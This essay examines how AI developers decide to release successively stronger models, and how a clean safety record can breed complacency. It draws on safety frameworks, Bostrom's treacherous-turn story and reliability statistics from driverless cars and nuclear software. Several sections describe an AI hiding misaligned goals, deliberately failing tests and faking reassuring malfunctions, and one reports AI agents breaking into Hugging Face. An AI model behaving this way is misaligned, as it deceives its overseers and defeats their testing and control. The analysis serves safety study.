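# Release decisions for successively stronger AI models, and how a safe record can breed complacency

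## What is decided when an AI model is released, and what counts as complacency?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their competitors train one artificial intelligence (AI) model after another, usually each more capable than the last. For each new model, the company must make a release decision, which covers whether to make the model available, when, to whom and with what safeguards. These models are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings, called weights, that a training process adjusts automatically. Nobody can yet reliably predict from the weights what a model will do, so developers learn about its behaviour mostly by testing it and watching people use it.

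A company's track record is the observed history of its earlier models in use, including whether they caused serious harm. A good track record makes the next release easier to approve, and sometimes it should. The company has become complacent when its record makes approval easier than the evidence justifies. Outsiders will find it hard to tell complacency from justified confidence, since in both cases they see the company growing more relaxed about its models.

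Tarn, an invented company, has released four AI models without serious harm. It tested the fourth for eight weeks before anyone outside the company could use it. The fifth is more capable, but Tarn gives it only four weeks of testing. These testing times alone don't show whether Tarn is being complacent.

### Safety frameworks, capability thresholds and system cards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which abilities it regards as dangerous, how it tests for them and what safeguards it must have before it goes ahead. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025. Nine included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development. The companies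 wrote their own rules, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer has undertaken to apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, High and Critical, for each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives a person with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. Critical means a new kind of route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At High the safeguards must be in place before release, at Critical already during development. In September 2026, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company placed a model at Critical in cybersecurity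 for the first time. It had concluded that Astra, with the right tools, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. (OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported; the details given here come from version 2, of April 2025.)

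A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. When OpenAI announced version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, it promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier model. The company may shorten or redact them to protect safety or trade secrets, so the public reads a summary of the information the decision-makers saw.

### The release pipeline, from training to published weights

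The release process begins when a company's leadership decides to train a model. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) recommended in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers first study weaker models, both earlier products and small experimental ones, to forecast what the planned model will be able to do, and write a risk assessment. Developers would then test the model at regular intervals during training to decide whether to continue. Companies sometimes delay training. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pre-training, the first large phase of training, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. In the essay announcing the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the danger of losing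 control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back.

During training, a company can still reverse almost everything. It can pause the run, train a smaller model or delete the result. The exception is harm that the model does to the outside world during development. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) alone. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

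The next stage is internal deployment, when the company's own staff use the model for practical work, often before any outsider has seen it. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it is deployed outside the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also describes a review before internal deployment. Companies' documents for regulators cover this stage less fully. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May to explain how the company meets Californian and European rules, covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might circumvent oversight. A company can cut off its employees' access within minutes, but it takes longer to undo the work they did with the model, such as code that now runs in its own systems. Anthropic's report therefore treats irreversible threats from internal use separately from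 reversible ones.

Testing overlaps with both of these stages, but most of it usually falls between the end of training and the first outside access, which is where Tarn makes its cut. Under OpenAI's framework, staff run automated tests with pass marks fixed in advance and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reads the report and either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a "deep dive", which may mean laboratory studies or experts trying to draw out dangerous behaviour (red-teaming). A model over a threshold also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could come about, the safeguard against each, the evidence that it works and the remaining risk.

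How much outsiders take part in testing varies. OpenAI gave more than 100 external red-teamers access to successive versions of GPT-4o for several months before its launch in 2024, according to the company's account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme in which AI companies describe their practices. The framework commits OpenAI to outside testing only where the company judges it warranted and where it is available and feasible. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed longer audits by independent bodies, which would not be tied to any launch and would also cover training and internal use, according to the Russian-language news item *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026). A company testing a model is not committed to releasing it unless it has already announced a launch date, so Shevlane and colleagues advised against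 firm promises to customers and investors.

At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides whether to go ahead with a release. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and may decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them both, and the board can reverse a decision. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee can also delay a release until the company has resolved its safety concerns. For models covered by its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. Government regulators may gain a larger role. Mathur reports that Amodei wants them to have the power to block releases, and even training and internal use, where they find the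 risk unacceptable.

Many developers open a model to selected users first. The developer knows who these users are and can withdraw their access, but it can't take back text or code they have already obtained. Shevlane and colleagues describe developers gradually widening access as evidence about safety builds up from tests and small-scale use. This is called staged release when it is done with one model. Iterative deployment is the policy of releasing a series of gradually stronger models to learn from each.

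General availability means that any customer can use the model. The company still runs it on computers under its control, so it can add filters, ban accounts or take the model down. But the number of people who may find a harmful use rises from dozens or thousands to millions, and customers who have built products on the model will resist if the company tries to withdraw it. Shevlane and colleagues argued that testing has to continue after release because no developer can fully anticipate how a model will behave once users find new applications and new ways of prompting it.

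Some developers go further and publish the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then copy the model, run it unobserved and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer can publish a better version but cannot recall the old one. Under OpenAI's framework, publishing an existing model's weights can require a new assessment, in which testers should also try to find what an attacker could bring out by training the model further. The harm from Tarn's missing four weeks depends heavily on how widely the company releases its model. Suppose the model has a flaw that testers would have found in the sixth week. If they do find it, the launch is late. If customers find it first, the company has to repair it in a hurry, and if the weights are already public, the problem is permanent.

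### Complacency and three things that look like it

Complacency is confidence that rises, or scrutiny that falls, by more than the evidence from earlier releases warrants. Confidence is what the people who decide believe about the risk. Scrutiny is what they do to check, including the weeks of testing, the number of testers, and how thoroughly a reviewer investigates an odd result. Either can change without the other. Tarn could keep all eight weeks of testing and still dismiss an alarming result in the seventh because earlier alarms had come to nothing. It could also let testing shrink out of habit while its staff still described the risk exactly as before.

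The evidence warrants whatever a careful person with the same information, and no stake in the launch, would conclude on the day of the decision. Whether a release was complacent therefore doesn't depend on whether it turned out well or ended in disaster. The definition also allows for degrees of complacency. If the evidence supported a cut from eight weeks to seven, Tarn cut three weeks too many.

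Tarn could also have good reason to cut its testing from eight weeks to four. Suppose that it has automated its tests, so that computers do in four weeks everything that staff used to do in eight, and that a few slow trials by experts have confirmed the automated results. OpenAI's framework relies on this combination to keep up with more frequent launches. Or suppose that the fifth model is the fourth with a little extra training and the same filters. The track record may also be part of the justification. When OpenAI assesses a safeguard, the evidence it is prepared to consider includes how often users got past the protections of earlier models and how well its monitoring teams performed. If Tarn's filter has withstood a year of attacks and now protects the fifth model, that record is evidence about the filter, but Tarn learns little from it about what the fifth model could do for somebody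 who got past the filter.

Now suppose the staff tell the chief executive in a memo that the tests of hacking ability need the full eight weeks. They put the chance of serious harm at one in fifty with those tests and one in twenty without, and they note that a competitor will launch in a month. The chief executive believes the memo and releases the model anyway. This is a knowing gamble under competitive pressure. Tarn has accepted more risk to keep its place in the market, though nobody there has become more confident that the model is safe. Such a gamble may well be worse than complacency, but it needs a different remedy, because more evidence will not change the decision of someone who already believes the warning, whereas a binding rule or an agreement with the competitor might.

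OpenAI has published the conditions under which it might lower its safeguards in response to a competitor. It would first have to confirm that the competitor had released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It would then have to judge that lowering its own did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the competitor. A company that followed these terms could still be criticized, but not for complacency, because it would be lowering its safeguards deliberately.

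Ignorance of a risk is not complacency if the company's track record did not cause it. Suppose the four lost weeks had been spent on long automated office tasks, which Tarn's managers thought measured product quality. Nobody knew that only these tasks would have revealed the fifth model's ability to break into other computers. Tarn would have dropped them just as readily for a first model, when it had no track record. But Tarn would be complacent if the fourth model's testers had left a warning about exactly this risk and nobody opened the file because nothing had ever gone wrong. In that case, Tarn could have learned of the risk and did not bother because of its record.

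In the plainly complacent version of the story, the tests take as long as they always did and the new model is much more capable than the old one. Nobody writes a memo weighing the added risk. The only reason given in the request for a four-week schedule is that the last four launches went smoothly, and the people who sign the request sincerely believe that the danger has gone down. If they had reread the test report on the fourth model, they would have found that the model tried to break into a practice network and failed only because it wasn't good enough.

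A release will often involve both gambling and complacency. The adviser who wrote the memo can be gambling while the executive who skimmed it is complacent, and people who want to launch may talk themselves into believing that the model is safe. A written justification of the kind OpenAI now prepares would help an investigator tell these apart. If Tarn had recorded that it considered the fourth model safe for as long as it could not get into the practice network, anyone could check whether the fifth model could get in.

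### Why the question arises for a series

When Tarn decides whether to release its fifth model, that model has no customers and has been used only in Tarn's own tests and offices, so the clean record comes entirely from the four models before it. An airline that cites ten years of safe flights is usually talking about aircraft of the same design. A developer that cites its earlier models is talking about systems it replaced because the new one can do more.

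OpenAI acknowledged one form of the difficulty in 2025. "Until now, our models' own limitations have given us confidence", it wrote of the dangers its framework tracks, and it expected to need reliable safeguards instead. That confidence is no longer justified once models lose those limitations, and a series of launches without incident doesn't show when that will happen. OpenAI added in a footnote that past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but that new kinds of risk may require significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

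Developers nevertheless use the record of earlier models, and have to. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic cites experience with its earlier models as one of several reasons to think that its newer ones are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (a general tendency to pursue ends that their makers did not intend) that nobody has noticed. It also lists, as a limitation of its case, the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale. Approvals can also carry over more routinely. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that the company has compressed or fine-tuned from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in ability. This saves work when the new model is much like the old one, but somebody has to judge whether it is. A staged release would let Tarn's fifth model build its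 own record, but the company would have to admit the first users before that record existed.

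## Why might a record of safe AI make the next system more dangerous?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, described how a long run of safe AI could lead careful researchers to release a catastrophic one. The passage comes from chapter 8 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and he wrote it as a story about the coming decades. As a list of premises, it goes like this:

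1. Narrow AI systems, which each do one kind of job, drive trucks and control military drones. Now and then one of them kills somebody, and investigators trace the accident to an error of judgement by the system.
2. Engineers build smarter systems, which make fewer errors, and accidents become rarer.
3. People conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is.
4. A research group comes close to building a machine with general intelligence, and people extend the same conclusion to it.
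5. The group tests its system in a sandbox. The more intelligent the researchers make it, the more its behaviour reassures them.
6. The researchers let it out.
7. The system has passed the level beyond which more intelligence makes an AI more dangerous.

If all seven hold, the researchers release the most dangerous system anyone has built at the moment when they feel surest of it.

The people in Bostrom's story have good reason to reach the conclusion in premise 3, which he describes as a lesson from data and statistics, "not armchair philosophizing". It is true for trucks and drones. After each accident, some people call for regulation and others for smarter machines, and the smarter machines do reduce accidents, so the public learns that better AI is the way to fix dangerous AI. The mistake comes in premise 4, when people apply this lesson about machines that each do one job to a machine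 that could do nearly any job.

Bostrom imagines someone who still objects as the researchers prepare to open the sandbox. He compares her to Cassandra, the Greek prophetess nobody believed, and lists five reasons people would dismiss her warning. First, earlier alarmists predicted intolerable harm from robots, and events kept proving them wrong. Second, smarter systems have been more reliable so far, and the new one can even improve itself. Third, large industries have a stake in the technology, governments consider it vital to the economy and defence, and eminent scientists have built careers on it. Fourth, the researchers are excited about a machine their field has worked towards for most of a century. Fifth, the sandbox tests have gone as well as they could.

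The money, careers and excitement at stake explain why so many people would like to conclude that the system is safe to release, but they aren't evidence that it is. Past false alarms deserve some weight, since people who have often been wrong may be wrong again, but it matters what they were wrong about. If they predicted that driverless trucks would crash more often than human drivers, the accident figures refute that prediction but have little bearing on a warning about a machine that could plan against its owners. A public that remembers only "scares about robots" will discount the new warning anyway. The trend and the tests are real evidence, but Bostrom claims that both can mislead at the same point.

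### The pivot point and the treacherous turn

Bostrom writes that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". He uses "pivot" for the point where more intelligence starts to make a machine more dangerous. A machine can do harm by failing at its task, as when a driverless truck misjudges a bend, or by achieving the goal its makers gave it when that goal differs from what they had in mind. More intelligence makes failures rarer, but it also gives a machine with a faulty goal more ways to pursue that goal and makes the machine harder to stop.

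Some invented numbers illustrate how this affects a track record. Let F be the expected harm from failures and S the expected harm from unwanted successes. Suppose F starts at 100 and S at 1, and with each new generation of machines F halves and S doubles. Total harm over the first six generations is then 101, 52, 29, 20.5, 22.25 and about 35. Someone watching the first four generations would see only improvement, but the fifth is worse than the fourth. An observer who counted the two kinds of harm separately would see S doubling from the start. In Bostrom's story, even that observer gets little warning, because S stays near zero until the machine is strong and then rises sharply.

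A machine with exactly the right goal would always have S = 0 and would never pivot, so premise 7 depends on the goal being wrong in some way that matters. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar John Danaher (2015) sets out Bostrom's three reasons for expecting such a goal to be disastrous. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so an intelligent machine may not be benevolent. Most goals give a machine reason to acquire resources, including those that people live on. And the first superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at achieving its goals, might gain too great a lead for anyone to resist it.

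Bostrom calls the resulting change in behaviour the treacherous turn. The AI cooperates while it is weak, increasingly so as it gets smarter, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough. He describes two ways this could happen.

One possibility is that an AI with goals its makers would reject behaves well because it has worked out that they won't release it otherwise. It might also deliberately fail some of the harder tests so that its capabilities don't alarm anyone. Bostrom adds that the AI might not care about its own survival, provided that the engineers will build a successor with similar goals. It could then malfunction in an interesting and reassuring way. The engineers would shut it down, study what went wrong, believe they had learned something valuable and put more trust in the next system. This last deception is the worst for a company that releases models in a series,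 because it works through the lessons the company draws from its own record.

An AI can also become dangerous without having plotted anything at the start. Suppose that its final goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers, being charming and earning money, and it gets better at all of these as it becomes more capable. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and reliably. It implants them if nobody can stop it, and otherwise may hide the idea until it is stronger. The AI concealed nothing before this discovery, so even a perfect inspection of its mind a week earlier would have found only the goal that everyone had approved.

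### Complacency without a deceptive AI

Premises 1, 2, 5 and 7 are about how often machines fail, how they behave in tests and what they become capable of. Premises 3, 4 and 6 are about what people believe and decide. The premises in one group can be true even if some in the other are false. For example, if premise 7 turned out to be false, the released system would do no harm, but the researchers would still have been complacent, because they relied on accident figures for trucks to judge a different kind of machine.

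Complacency can also end in disaster when the AI deceives nobody. Suppose Tarn's fifth model can break into the practice network that the fourth could not, but has no aims of its own and does what users ask. An extortionist asks it to shut down a hospital's computers, and it does. It would also have broken into the practice network if Tarn had asked, but Tarn had dropped that test because it trusted its safety record.

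Ordinary testing would have prevented that disaster, but it might not prevent a treacherous turn, which could fool even a company that never shortened its testing and read every result with suspicion. Such a company would need tests that the AI cannot recognise, or other evidence. Complacency also makes deception easier, because a company that expects good news will rarely run the slow, awkward tests that might catch a system pretending to be safe.

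Bostrom gives people a large part in the story to show how past success could persuade a project that the danger of an AI that plays nice is not worth worrying about. As Danaher notes, Bostrom tells the story after warning against being too confident that any credible project would find this danger too obvious to overlook.

### Does any amount of good behaviour count?

Danaher considers the obvious reply to Bostrom, which is to keep the AI in a sandbox, test it many times in realistic simulations and release it only if it behaves well throughout. This reply assumes that we can infer what the AI is like from how it seems. Bostrom rejects that assumption because a hostile AI that wanted to get out would behave well too.

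Danaher compares this with a debate about God. Some philosophers argue that certain suffering, such as that of a deer burning unseen in a forest fire, seems to serve no purpose and therefore probably serves none, which is evidence against a good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists reply that people understand too little of God's reasons to move from "seems pointless" to "is pointless". Critics object that, by the same reasoning, someone who finds a bleeding child tied to a tree could not know whether to help, since the suffering might serve some greater good.

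Bostrom's argument may have a similar drawback. Danaher argues that if an AI can always be pretending to be safe, people should treat every AI with a paralysing suspicion, including those already in use. His examples, from 2015, are Google's self-driving car and IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, which might have been biding their time. One could conclude that the idea is absurd, since people rightly carry on as if the sun will rise tomorrow even though, as David Hume pointed out, no number of past sunrises proves that it will. Or one could accept the suspicion, in which case people should stop AI research and hope that no existing system has already turned against people. Danaher doesn't choose between these conclusions, but he thinks writers on AI risk give bare possibilities too much weight. He also finds it unclear from the book whether any amount of testing would satisfy Bostrom.

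Good behaviour is evidence of safety to the extent that a dangerous system would have behaved differently. A bank that watches a new cashier for a year learns a lot about her arithmetic, because nobody who is bad at sums can hide it for that long. It learns less about her honesty if she knew where the cameras were, because a thief would also have behaved well in front of them. The bank can guard against theft without assuming that all cashiers are thieves, by counting the till on days when she isn't expecting it and limiting how much cash she can reach.

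Bostrom's doubt is narrower than Hume's, which applies to every inference from past to future. It applies only to a system that could understand it was being tested and gain something by passing. Nobody in 2015 had reason to think Watson could do this, so its years of harmless quiz-playing were good evidence about it. Such evidence gets weaker as systems become more able to recognise and exploit a test, and one can calculate by how much. A developer can therefore accept the treacherous turn as a real possibility and still learn from a track record, as long as it asks which of its past systems could have deceived anyone.

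Danaher is still partly right after this reply, because discounting a passed test does not show that the system is dangerous. If safe and dangerous systems would both pass, the tester should be exactly as worried after the test as before, so Bostrom has to justify the initial worry with his arguments about goals and power.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticises *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run an AI company, Mechanize, whose critics tell them that its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the dispute. Their essay points out that millions of people use AI every day and hardly anyone catches it plotting. They consider it closer to theology than to science to dismiss all this as possible pretence.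 A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, they argue, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

The comparison works better for small harms than for large ones. A colleague who has brought cookies every Friday for years could have poisoned the office on any of those Fridays, so her restraint is evidence about her. An AI too weak to seize power hasn't shown restraint by not seizing it. But it may have had thousands of chances to cheat on a task or mislead a user, and its developer can learn something from how it behaved. Barnett and colleagues are also right that a theory that predicts good behaviour until the day of the disaster needs evidence other than that good behaviour to support it.

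### The weakest premise

The premises about people are the easiest to believe. People often trust what has worked before, and a group that has spent years on a machine will want to use it. Premise 7 requires a goal that is somewhat wrong and a machine powerful enough for the error to matter, which is a lot to assume but not far-fetched. Premise 5 is weaker than all of these, at least in the form the story depends on, where test results keep improving until the release.

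An AI with goals its makers would reject can produce a safe record only if it hides those goals well from the first time it has reason to. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be a brief period, which he calls the conception of deception, when the AI has realised that it should hide something but hasn't yet done so. In a passage that Danaher quotes, he suggests that the AI might quickly conceal the realisation itself and go on planning in private. That is possible, but the AI would have to be expert at deception almost as soon as it thought of it. A system that had only just become able to deceive would more likely do it badly, and somebody might notice.

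The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a related argument in 2016. According to *Treacherous Turn*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, he held that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because a web of lies soon becomes complicated. Some writers call his scenario the "sordid stumble". According to the entry, the outcome depends on how common deception is, how complex and fragile human values are, and how much easier it is to train a system to be capable than to be good. Many tasks reward general ability, but if few of them also reward the right values, a system could become skilled at lying before it acquired those values.

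Barnett and colleagues also expect warnings because they see a long stretch between an AI that is too weak to kill everyone and one that could. Yudkowsky and Soares call these two conditions "before" and "after". They argue that engineers can test their methods only in the first condition, and that the methods have to work on the first attempt in the second, when the AI must never try to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. They argue that AIs will also pass through stages at which they can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and that people can find and correct problems during those stages. OpenAI made this kind of correction when it changed its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

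To support the argument, they write that OpenAI's models became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. This trend may be real, but it only repeats premise 2. In Bostrom's story, models keep getting safer until the pivot, so we can't tell from past improvement whether a pivot lies ahead. The point about intermediate stages is the better argument, and it doesn't depend on the trend.

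If premise 5 fails and the AI does stumble in the sandbox, the researchers still have to decide what the stumble means. In the first half of the story, people had plenty of warnings, such as truck crashes and drones killing civilians, and each time engineers fixed the problem by building something smarter. Researchers with that habit might treat a clumsy lie as one more fault, train the system until the lie no longer appeared, then retest it and record a success. Bostrom's researchers make "some further adjustments" before their final results come out perfect, and he doesn't say what they adjusted.

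## When is a clean record evidence about a stronger model?

Suppose a company has released ten models and none has caused a disaster. What the company can conclude about the eleventh depends on what that model has in common with the first ten. Engineers who assess nuclear plants, trains and driverless cars face a similar question whenever they replace a system that has worked well or move it somewhere new, and they have found ways to quantify the answer. The company's record is the strongest evidence if nothing relevant has changed, so the calculation starts with that case.

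### Ten releases at the same risk

Suppose every release has the same chance p of ending in disaster, independent of the others. The chance of ten clean releases in a row is then (1 − p)^10. If p were 26%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so ten clean releases put the 95% upper bound on the risk per release at 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). They are strong evidence against a risk of one in two, but if the risk were one in five, a company would still get through ten releases without a disaster about 11% of the time. To bring the bound down to 1%, it would need 299 clean releases.

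An upper bound is a pessimistic figure, and the company might reasonably ask for a best estimate. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After ten clean releases, it puts the chance of a disaster on the eleventh at 1/12, or about 8%. On the same assumptions, the chance of at least one disaster in the next ten releases is 48%.

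Laplace's rule assumes that every value of p between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely before the first release. Anyone who believed that would have put the chance of disaster from the first model at 50% and should not have released it. A company that started out more confident will estimate a risk below 1/12, but its reassurance then comes partly from its starting belief.

That belief can matter a great deal. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel without a fatality before anyone could claim, with 95% confidence, that they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers in 2013 had about one fatality per 92 million miles. The classical method, which leaves prior beliefs out, requires 275 million clean miles. Engineers who were already 90% sure that their car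 was a hundred times safer than a human needed only 69 million, while engineers who were 10% sure needed 476 million. (Confidence means different things in the two methods. The classical method limits how often an unsafe car would get through, whereas the other gives a probability that the car is safe.)

The figures of 69 and 476 million come from conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. When the data contain few or no failures, details she made up for convenience can determine the result. In the conservative version, she states only what she can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is below this target". The method then uses whichever beliefs consistent with that statement give the least favourable conclusion. In the driving example, those beliefs are a 90% chance that the car only just meets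 its target and a 10% chance that it is very slightly worse than a human driver, because a car that is barely too dangerous is the hardest to catch in a test.

The engineers could base their 90% confidence on a simple backup system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which they can verify separately from the neural networks that do the driving. A developer of language models can build filters and monitors around a model, but if these also depend on neural networks, it can't verify them in the same way. The developer therefore has less reason to start out confident and needs more evidence from the model's record.

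The company could object that its record consists of billions of conversations rather than ten models, and for judging any one model, that is fair. A billion conversations without a disaster put the upper bound for that model at about three disasters per billion conversations, provided people go on using it in the same way. But the eleventh model is new, and the company has seen how only ten models turned out, however many conversations each one had.

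The amount of detail the company recorded also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor in a driverless car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can brake unnecessarily or miss a hazard, and in their invented log of 50,000 decisions it makes each mistake twice. An assessor who sees only "four failures" doesn't know how many hazards the monitor missed. Salako and Muhammad find that even cautious use of a log with so little detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

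They also point out that when the monitor brakes, nobody sees whether the car would have crashed otherwise, so engineers have to simulate it. An AI developer has the same difficulty with a blocked request, since it can't observe what the user would have done with the answer. A record of "no serious harm so far" could belong to a model that could not have done harm, one that could have but was stopped, or one that did harm nobody traced back to it.

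### When the system or its setting changes

Standards for industrial electronics and for road vehicles allow engineers to rely on a component's operating history, which is called a "proven in use" argument. After a change, the argument becomes that the new system is "no worse than the existing system". French railway law requires that changes leave the system at least as safe as before, and the US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval route for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

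These rules don't determine how much the old evidence should count. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, complain that assessors often reuse all of it or none. They use conservative Bayesian inference to find a middle course, in which old evidence counts only through the assessor's confidence that the new case is no worse than the old one.

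In their example, a driverless car has worked through autumn and winter in one city and will now drive there in spring and summer. Difficult scenarios, such as rain in the dark, make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. She wants to show that the car fails in fewer than one summer scenario in 1,000. With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, she can be 84.4% confident of this. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises her confidence to 89.9%, so they replace about 120 summer scenarios. The benefit levels off as the winter record grows, because she can't learn from more winter driving whether winter is a good guide to summer.

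The car is the same in both seasons, and only the weather, light and traffic change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the car for future work. They also consider only a move from a harder season to an easier one. A company that releases a stronger AI model changes the system, and its customers will probably give the new model harder work than the old one. The ratio of 1,000 to 120 therefore can't be carried over to AI.

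*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) deals with the opposite case, where new software replaces old software in the same job and the same place, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear plant's reactor. Suppose the assessor knows that the old system fails once in 1,000 times, and she is 90% confident that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the new system fails once in 1,000 times if she is right and every time if she is wrong. Its expected failure rate is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 10%. More data about the old system would not improve this figure, because the example assumes she already knows its failure rate exactly.

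Tests of the new system help much faster. In a version of the example where the assessor is 99% sure that the old system's failure rate is at most one in 1,000, the worst case for the new system starts at about 11%. It falls to 0.5% after the new system passes ten tests and to about 0.1% after it passes 1,000. The tests help this much only if they resemble real use. But the example suggests that when Tarn, the invented company, cut its testing from eight weeks to four, it gave up some of the evidence that would have been most useful.

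An assessor who is certain that a new system is no worse than the old one can still be too optimistic about it. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this can happen even if she takes the obvious precaution of starting with the same beliefs about the new system that she holds about the old one, then updating them as the new system passes tests. If the old system was terrible, an improved version may be merely bad, and a bad system is more likely than a terrible one to pass a run of tests.

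The calculation can also be applied to software updates, which are more like AI releases. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers a hypothetical driverless car that is updated from version A to version B after A has covered 69 million miles without a fatality, enough to show with 95% confidence that A is as safe as a human driver. If an assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further miles. If she is 99% confident, B needs about 19 million miles of its own without a fatality, and if she is 80% confident, about 170 million.

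The last figure is odd, because version A needed only 69 million miles to support the same claim from scratch. But A's engineers were 90% sure from the start, on other grounds, that it was a hundred times safer than a human, whereas B's assessor has only her 80% confidence in the comparison. Good independent evidence about a new version's design can therefore be worth more than a long record of the old one. The paper also finds that, unless she is certain that B is no worse than A, adding miles to A's record eventually increases the number B must drive. An extremely long clean record suggests that A is almost perfect, which makes it more likely that B is worse. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case.

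A company's products may have been getting safer for years, but that doesn't mean every update is an improvement. For driverless cars, the same paper therefore rejects extending the trend to the next version as a basis for safety decisions. The forecast that matters is the one for the latest version, and someone who relied on the trend would find out that this version was less safe only when it failed. The statistic that companies most often report for driverless cars, the number of times a human driver takes over, can fall because the cars have improved, but it can also fall because drivers who have come to trust them are watching the road less closely.

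Littlewood and colleagues suggest that an engineer who adds a safety check to an otherwise unchanged system has good grounds for confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one on the failures the check is meant to catch. Replacing one part with a better part gives weaker grounds, because the specification for the new part may be wrong about what the whole system needs. They also mention the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused the guidance platform from Ariane 4. The belief that the new rocket would be no more demanding for the platform turned out to be wrong.

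OpenAI's lighter rule for compressed or fine-tuned versions of a model below its High threshold rests on a "no worse" argument, which is fairly good because the company has made a limited change to something it has already assessed. When OpenAI counts a filter's performance on earlier models as evidence, it has to assume that attackers will try no harder to get past the filter when it protects a more capable model. That seems doubtful, because they would gain more by succeeding.

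For a newly trained and more capable model, the developer also has to define "worse". It may be 99% sure that the new model makes fewer mistakes than the last one, but not be as sure that it wouldn't be more useful to an extortionist. The engineers' methods assume that the system's job stays the same, but customers buy a stronger model because it can do things the old one could not.

### When danger begins at an unknown level of capability

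A stronger model may be dangerous precisely because it is stronger. To see what this does to a track record, give each model a capability score, and suppose that models below some level T are harmless while any model at or above T causes a disaster. Nobody knows where T is. Let F(c) be the probability, judged before the first release, that T is no higher than c. Once the company has released a model at c₁ without disaster, T must be above c₁. The chance that the next model, at c₂, causes a disaster is then

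[F(c₂) − F(c₁)] / [1 − F(c₁)].

The numerator is the chance that T lies between the two models. Dividing by the denominator accounts for the company having already ruled out values of T up to c₁.

The numbers and scale below are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real distribution of T. Each model scores 10 points higher than the one before it, so the first release takes the company from 0 to 10 and the sixth from 50 to 60.

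| Belief about T before the first release | Risk of the first step | Risk of the sixth step, after five clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 | 10% | 20% |
| Exponential distribution with a mean of 100 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Chance that T lies above c is 10/(10 + c) | 50% | 14% |

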